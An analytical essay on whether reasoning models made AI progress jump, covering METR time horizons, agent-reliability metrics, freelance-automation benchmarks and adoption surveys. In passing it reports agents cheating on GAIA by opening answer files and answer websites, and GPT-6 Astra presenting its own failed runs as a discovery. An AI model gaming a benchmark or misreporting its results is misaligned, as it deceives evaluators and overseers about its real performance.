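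*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* sets how steeply the predicted chance of success falls as *t* increases, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which that chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each problem, so the horizon reflects how long the work would take a recent hire or a freelancer. An employee who knew the project would probably be faster.

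In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with no obvious break. That looked like good evidence for gradual progress. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates using 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The ranges in the table are METR's confidence intervals.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
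|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure did not change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the models before 2023. For models from 2024 onwards, the trend is about 1.8 times as fast as the long-run trend on the original tasks and 2.2 times as fast on the revised tasks. Epoch AI used the revised horizons in its own study, so its agreement with METR is not independent confirmation.

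Some of the additional speed came from the new tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It prefers the revised set but warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

The measurement is least certain for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. It put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about twelve hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

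### How many years the jump was worth

Epoch AI has also expressed the benefit of the new training in computing power, by estimating how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match a reasoning model. The researchers plotted the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against the computation used to pretrain them and fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. They then found the amount of computation at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the amount used to pretrain GPT-4o. This ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain.

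The ratio was about nine for o1 on GPQA Diamond. It ranged from 1 to 100 across several mathematics and science tests of OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude models, with a central estimate of about ten. Companies probably used less than 20% more training computation to get this gain.

A gain of *G* can be turned into years if we know the factor *g* by which computation for leading models normally grows in a year:

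years = ln *G* / ln *g*

If *g* is 4.5, roughly the pace before o1, a tenfold gain equals about 1.5 years of growth in computation. The full range of gains, from 1 to 100 times, equals zero to about three years. If computation grew only threefold a year, a tenfold gain would equal 2.1 years.

Companies also improve their methods every year, which complicates the conversion. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates that these improvements cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three to four a year. Combining that with the growth in computation shortens the time for a tenfold gain from 1.5 years to about ten months. But the GPT models on Epoch AI's curve improved in method as well as size, so a tenfold step along the curve already includes some of that progress, and 1.5 years is probably the more accurate estimate.

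METR's time horizons allow a rough check. On the revised tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and o3, released 25 months later, had one of 121 minutes. If horizons double every 196 days, o3 arrived about eight months earlier than expected from GPT-4's horizon. It arrived about a year and a half earlier than expected from the horizon of GPT-4o, which was about five minutes in May 2024. But GPT-4o had barely improved on GPT-4 and was behind the trend, so some of that year and a half was catching up, which AI Impacts would exclude.

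All of these figures are far below ten years, AI Impacts' lower threshold. To reach that threshold at the same rate of growth, reasoning training would have had to improve models as much as a roughly 3.4-million-fold increase in computation. The jump would also have counted clearly against the capability claim if it had amounted to several years of progress within a few months across many kinds of task, but it did not.

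The estimates have serious weaknesses, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Few models have both published scores and known training computation, and nobody outside OpenAI can be sure which model o3 was built from. Reasoning models also get some of their advantage by writing more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to the extra tokens and half to training. Customers have to pay for those extra tokens with every answer. The gain also depends on the test, and on one where reasoning models do no better, it is a factor of one, which means no improvement.

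The ten-year threshold is a coarse test for AI. It was designed for cathedrals and cotton gins as well as computers, and ten years before o1 there were no large language models. AI moves so fast that 1.5 years of progress at the old doubling time makes the time horizon about seven times as long. Those 1.5 years are also not much shorter than the two-year round of institutional learning in the earlier illustration, so the jump can be too small to meet AI Impacts' threshold and still be hard for a regulator to handle.

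The faster pace soon adds more to the lead than the initial jump did. If AI started 1.5 years ahead of its former trend and then progressed 2.5 times as fast as before, it would be three years ahead after one year and ten years ahead after less than six.

### Did the faster trend last?

The LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gave a plausible reason to expect the acceleration to be temporary. It suggested that companies were rapidly raising their spending on reinforcement learning until it matched their spending on pretraining, and that this source of acceleration would run out once the two were level. The result would be a one-time shift that moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

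In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found that the slope of the best ECI scores over time roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and stayed roughly constant afterwards. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of the change at first. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their slope also roughly doubled in late 2025.

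METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that second acceleration using the company's internal data and interviews. It concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

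METR guessed that AI's contribution to research caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may just be the effect of adopting large-scale reinforcement learning late. If reasoning models had doubled the industry's pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, progress should now be four times as fast as before. But each company's pace has doubled only once, with the doublings about a year apart. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. AI assistance and late adoption could both be part of the explanation, but they imply different futures, because a company can catch up with a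 training method only once.

The question of a jump or a slope came up again with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The company's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. There are too few models to determine how much of the gain was a jump.

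If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both training computation and better methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

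This kind of growth could keep steepening without a sudden jump, as better models speed up the research that produces their successors. The straight lines that fitted the data up to April 2026 would then underestimate later growth.

A second set of data appeared in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate equal more than five years at the old one. This is a bigger departure from trend than any that reasoning models produced in 2024.

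That number is so large partly because the old trend was almost flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the fall is recovery after a stall, which AI Impacts' rules would not count as a discontinuity. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

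The flat stretch helps explain the jump of 2024. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's gains in that period therefore came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

Such gains have continued, at least among models that anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models predicted text equally well. Their ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

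Anthropic responded to OpenAI with its own data on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve back to 2023 but cautioned that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a steep drop in loss for an unreleased model from November, which also scored markedly higher on capability than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model at the time.

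OpenAI's loss departs from its trend, but two broader measures, ECI and METR's new index (MCI), do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a METR note on this discrepancy. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest measurements of public models. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker where the work required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design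 new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

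## Did reliability in real tasks rise as fast as the scores?

On most measures, reliability rose more slowly than benchmark scores, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it. A Princeton study found only small improvements in reliability, although one of its main measures can fall when an AI system gets better. METR's time horizons suggest that requiring a higher success rate delays progress by a year or more without slowing it much. AI systems failed at almost all paid freelance projects until early 2026. They have improved quickly since then but still fail at most.

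### What an average success rate hides

A benchmark score is usually an average over one attempt at each task, so it shows how often a system fails but not the pattern of its failures. Take an agent, meaning an AI system that works through a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Suppose it has an 80% chance of success on every run, whatever happened on earlier runs. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five runs is

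1 − 0.2^5 = 99.97%

but its chance of succeeding in all five is only

0.8^5 = 33%

The number that matters depends on the job. A programmer whose tests catch every wrong answer can run the agent until one attempt passes, so 99.97% is the relevant figure. But a customer-service agent that refunds the wrong amount has already paid out the money, and a later correct attempt doesn't undo that.

An agent could also score 80% by always completing the same four tasks in five and always failing the other one. Its manager could then find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person. Nobody can divide the work this way when failures happen at random, so someone has to check everything the agent does.

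Random failures also weaken the argument that low-stakes work will expose dangerous flaws. An agent that fails once in 100 runs has an 82% chance of getting through a 20-run trial without a mistake. Its owner may then give it more important work without having seen it fail.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) adapt ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics.

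| Dimension | Meaning | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Success or failure; mix of actions; order of actions; use of resources such as time and money |
| Robustness | The agent copes when conditions change | Accuracy with faulty tools, with altered data formats and with reworded instructions, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its results | Calibration (average confidence matches the success rate); discrimination (confidence is higher for successes than for failures); Brier score (combines the two) |
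| Safety | Failures do limited harm | Share of tasks with no broken rules; severity of the violations that occur |

The team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who had already argued publicly for the view that the results support. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say the team settled on its metrics before running any experiments, so that its hypothesis would not influence the choice.

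The researchers used two benchmarks to test 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

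Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also wrote five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but reported safety separately, because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

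Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents coped well with technical faults such as a tool timing out, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models stated more realistic confidence on average, but on GAIA they mostly got worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and their most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

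Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, with some exceptions, but that their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. The new training therefore seems to have improved reliability, but by less than the scores suggest. The comparison may be slightly unfair to reasoning models. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the other models' answers but had to run the reasoning models on their defaults because they had no such setting, which could make them look less consistent.

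Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more between runs.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes a later update covering 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The new models were noticeably more accurate, but their reliability again improved much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The update does not cover later models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

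The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, the names of some folders revealed which benchmark it was taking, and many agents went straight to websites that listed the answers. This cheating would have inflated the original study's accuracy scores. But a missing piece of software lowered the scores by making the agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these problems, and the general pattern remained.

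### When a better agent looks less consistent

The update also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the original formula was

consistency = 1 − *s*² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where *s*² is the sample variance of the results. Sample variance divides by one less than the number of runs, so with five runs the fraction came to 5/4 whenever the results differed at all. The score was then −0.25, which the software rounded up to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored no better than one that succeeded twice. After several readers pointed out the mistake, the researchers replaced the formula with

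consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The corrected scale is smoother, but it still treats constant failure and constant success alike. An agent that never solves a task gets a perfect 1. If its successor solves the task half the time, the score falls to 0. An agent with a 90% success rate scores 0.64, the same as one with a 10% success rate. Models that are just beginning to solve hard tasks can therefore score lower on consistency because they have improved.

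The scores on the Princeton University tracker fit this pattern. The least accurate agent got 16.7% of tasks right but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents. The agent with the lowest consistency score, 0.55, was right 50.3% of the time.

The researchers deliberately separated consistency from ability, since people can easily work around an agent that always fails at the same things. That separation makes sense for a manager dividing up work, but it is less helpful for judging whether newer models deserve more trust, because an agent that fails at a task every time is consistent but can't be trusted with that task. The share of tasks that an agent completes in all five runs would be a better guide, since consistent failure wouldn't raise it.

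Predictability has the opposite bias. The overall score measures it with the Brier score, which is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it would look more predictable as it became more accurate, even though its confidence would not help users tell successes from failures. Robustness, the remaining third of the overall score, was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so it had little room to rise.

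Whether the improvement in reliability looks small also depends on the scale, as it did with the benchmark scores. The tracker's overall reliability scores run from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, which implies comparing how far each agent falls short of perfection. The most reliable agent's shortfall is 0.13 and the least reliable agent's is 0.31, so the ratio is 2.4. The same two agents have error rates of 25.4% and 83.3%, a ratio of 3.3. Reliability still improves less than accuracy on this scale, but not by nearly as much. (This compares two agents and ignores their release dates, so it isn't an estimate of the trend.)

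The τ-bench results are also imprecise because they cover only 26 tasks. Each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, and the sampling error on a 70% success rate could be as large as nine points. Running each task five times doesn't make the set more representative of customer service.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the possibility that people might tolerate unpredictable errors if accuracy were high enough to make them rare. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think this would require an accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that language models are on course to reach it. Their experiments are too small to confirm that an agent has reached even 99.9%. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure. The study ran each agent five times on every task, for a total of 955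 runs per agent.

The study is good evidence that the agents it tested were erratic and poor at recognising their own mistakes, but much weaker evidence about how quickly reliability is improving.

### A stricter time horizon

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, the length of task at which its fitted curve predicts success four times out of five. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve, the 80% horizon is

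*t* = *h* / 4^(1/*β*)

The ratio of the two horizons therefore depends only on *β*. If *β* stays the same as models improve, the 80% horizon stays shorter but grows at the same percentage rate.

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds in March 2023. The first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes. The 50% horizon had grown about 250-fold, doubling roughly every 4.4 months, and the 80% horizon about 100-fold, doubling roughly every 5.2 months. Reliability at the stricter 80% standard lagged a little but rose at a broadly similar pace. This comparison is rough because it uses only two models, and the later estimate of about twelve hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would narrow the difference slightly. METR describes the two trends as very similar.

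Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about fourteen times its 80% horizon. If horizons double every 131 days, the revised estimate for models since 2023, the 80% horizon would take about 16 months to grow that much. A firm that needs an 80% success rate would therefore wait about 16 months longer than one that accepts 50% before handing over tasks of the same length. On these figures, unreliability gives institutions a little over a year of extra time.

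The 80% horizon is an average, so it doesn't show whether failures are random or predictable. A user could learn to avoid tasks that GPT-5 always failed. The rapid growth of stricter horizons is therefore compatible with the Princeton finding that agents remain inconsistent.

An 80% success rate is also far too low for much consequential work. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about nine seconds. That estimate is too uncertain to take literally, but it shows that a 14.5-hour horizon is a poor guide to how long a task the model can do almost flawlessly.

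The 80% horizon should remain measurable for longer than the 50% horizon, since an hour is well within the range of the existing tasks.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

Frequent mistakes can make a tool waste more time than it saves, an effect that trials with real workers can measure but benchmarks leave out. An update by METR (2026) describes a trial, run between February and June 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects. Researchers decided at random whether the developers could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial began after OpenAI released o1 and continued past the release of o3, so scores on programming tests were rising while AI was slowing these developers down.

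A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with AI making no difference.

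The pseudonymous writer TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated an average speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% for tasks on which the developers had predicted that AI would save substantial time.

These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join admitted to holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any problem that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

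METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Developers' reluctance to give up AI also suggests a speedup, but doesn't prove one, because the first trial showed that developers' estimates of how much time AI saved them could be quite unreliable.

Researchers can avoid the problem by letting everyone use AI and comparing models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. They were 1.8 times as fast, which is a big difference between two models released in the same year. But the task was the kind that suits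 these models best, because a computer can easily measure how fast a program runs. The pilot also had no group without AI.

### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests can also miss problems that matter to maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept into an open-source project. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench, the set of real software faults on which o3 had done well. They objected to poor code quality and to changes that ignored the project's conventions.

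If maintainers also rejected half of o3's passing code, its 69.1% score on SWE-bench Verified would fall to about 35%. Maintainers reject code by human programmers too, and some of the rejected changes may have needed only small repairs. The finding is also about the level of performance, not its growth. If maintainers always rejected half of the code that passed, the amount they accepted would rise in proportion to the scores. Only repeated reviews of newer models' code could show whether maintainers are accepting a larger share of it.

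METR found a similar gap. AI agents scored substantially lower when researchers judged their work as a whole than when it was graded automatically.

### Work that a client would accept

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes an AI benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The original freelancers spent more than 6,000 hours on the projects and earned over $140,000. An AI agent has to complete each project on its own, and human judges compare the result with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

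The best agent automated only 2.5% of the projects, or six, when the index appeared in October 2025, six months after OpenAI released o3. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the record rose only to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. It then rose to 6.3% with GPT-5.5, 8.3% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, with Claude Fable 5.

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%. US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining ones. With either score, Fable 5 was well ahead of every other model.

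The jump on paid projects from 2.5% to 15.8% is about 2.0 in log-odds. This is similar to o3's gain of 1.7 to 2.8 on FrontierMath, but it came more than a year later. Fable 5 still failed to match the freelancer on 84% of the projects.

Better models explain only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety also gave the new agents more professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models. A client could use the same methods, so the higher rate is real, but it doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

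Some of the failures were hard to spot. For a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that was supposed to underlie it was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety had built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with people about older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. An organisation that lets AI check the work of AI could easily miss the small failures it is supposed to learn from.

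The index also shows why time horizons don't apply to work in general. AI systems were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a professional can do fairly quickly.

Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are more self-contained than most jobs, so even a high score would not mean that AI could entirely replace a freelancer.

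### An employer's standard

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, which require knowledge of the organisation. It marked the results against the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

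In one small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. An automated check that the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed both mistakes.

Newer models have not closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and none met the employee standard. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

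Epoch AI nevertheless now partly automates one step in its daily work, making simple charts. It dropped this task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with more tasks as models reach the required standard. A rise from 50% to 65% of that standard may change little, because someone still has to check and repair the result, but a much smaller rise that reaches the standard can be enough for an employer to hand the task over.

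## Was adoption gradual?

In August 2024, the month before OpenAI released the preview of o1, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI. Most of them used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cited these figures in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as evidence that AI was spreading more slowly than popular accounts suggested. Both numbers have risen since, but neither seems to have jumped when reasoning models arrived. Programmers, however, took up AI very quickly, and in August 2025 OpenAI spread reasoning models within days by changing ChatGPT's default.

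### Four ways to count

People disagree about the speed of adoption partly because they count different things. They may count people who use AI at all, hours of use, firms that use it, or tasks that people hand over without checking the result.

| Measure (United States) | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI at all | 44.6% (third quarter of 2024) | 61.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
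| Work hours in which people use it | 4.1% (third quarter of 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (late October 2026) |
| Tasks handed over without review | No direct measure | No direct measure |

The first two rows come from Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists whose survey the essay cited. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* now puts use in the third quarter of 2024 at 44.6% instead of 40%, so the rise since then is 17 percentage points, not 22. Use rose by between 1.4 and 3.9 points each quarter. In the two quarters after the o1 preview, it rose by 1.7 and 1.6 points, among the smallest increases in the series. The economists count anyone who says they use generative AI, however rarely.

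Hours of use are a better guide to how much people's work has changed. The share of work hours in which people used generative AI rose by about half in seven quarters, from 4.1% to 6.3%, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The 4.1% is higher than the top of the essay's range for the same summer, which is 3.5%. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours*, take the midpoint between the fewest and the most hours that fit each person's answers, and they must have calculated the earlier range differently. Comparing 3.5% with 6.3% would therefore give a misleading rate of growth.

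Most of the increase in hours came from new users. The share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. If these people work average hours, AI assisted about 14.5% of a typical user's working time at the start and 16% at the end. That rise is small compared with the improvement in the models. At the 131-day doubling time that METR measured, the length of task they could complete grew almost thirtyfold over the same period.

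Workers estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours by mid-2026, up from 1.6%. Averaged across all workers, that is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. Such estimates can be far from accurate, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

Daily use is growing too. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 10% of workers used generative AI every workday in late 2024. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* puts daily use at 16% in August 2026, although the two surveys' questions differ. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

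### Which firms count as users

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. It then began asking about any business function, which added firms that used AI only for tasks such as drafting emails, and the share immediately rose to about 18%. The results before and after this change are not comparable.

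On the broader question, use grew from 17.3% in mid-November to 19.5% in early May 2026, then more than twice as fast to 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Bureau's results. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) found that the Bureau changed its wording again that month because an executive order required it to call AI "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

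Short-term trends in this survey can be misleading. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Bureau's data in which AI use by large companies appeared to be falling. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, use among firms with at least 250 employees, as measured by the broader question, had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

Most American firms are tiny, so a count of firms understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI over the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Bureau's 18% for late 2025 with a survey of workers, in which 41% used generative AI for their jobs. According to TechInformed, a survey of senior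 leaders found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. People also differ in how much use they think is worth reporting, and managers may not know whether their staff use AI.

In the working paper, 57% of firms that adopted AI used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing.

Firms' plans suggest that few were taken by surprise. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that actual use in June matched the plans. TechInformed, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reports that just over 20% expected at the end of 2025 to use it within six months, and just over 21% did. If reasoning models had suddenly made AI irresistible to business, many more firms should have adopted it than had planned to.

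### Work that nobody checks

The fourth measure matters most for safety, because a mistake does more harm if nobody checks the work, but it has the worst data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives indirect evidence: two thirds of the firms that used AI used it only to help people with their tasks. The other third is about 6% of all firms, and even these may check what the AI produces, so the share that let it work unreviewed could be much lower.

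ActivTrak, a company that sells software for monitoring employees' computer use, sorted 120,620 workers by how deeply they had integrated AI into their work. Only 2% were at the deepest stage in the second quarter of 2026, and those workers still approved the results. But the number at that stage had grown by 36% in one quarter, and at that rate it would more than triple in a year. ActivTrak's customers may not be typical, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

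### How an update spread reasoning models

For almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, ChatGPT users generally had to select one themselves, and few did. That changed with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, according to a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shortly afterwards (quoted in Willison, 2025). The share of free users who used a reasoning model on any given day rose from fewer than 1% before the release to 7% after it. Among subscribers to the Plus plan, who had better access, it rose from 7% to 24%.

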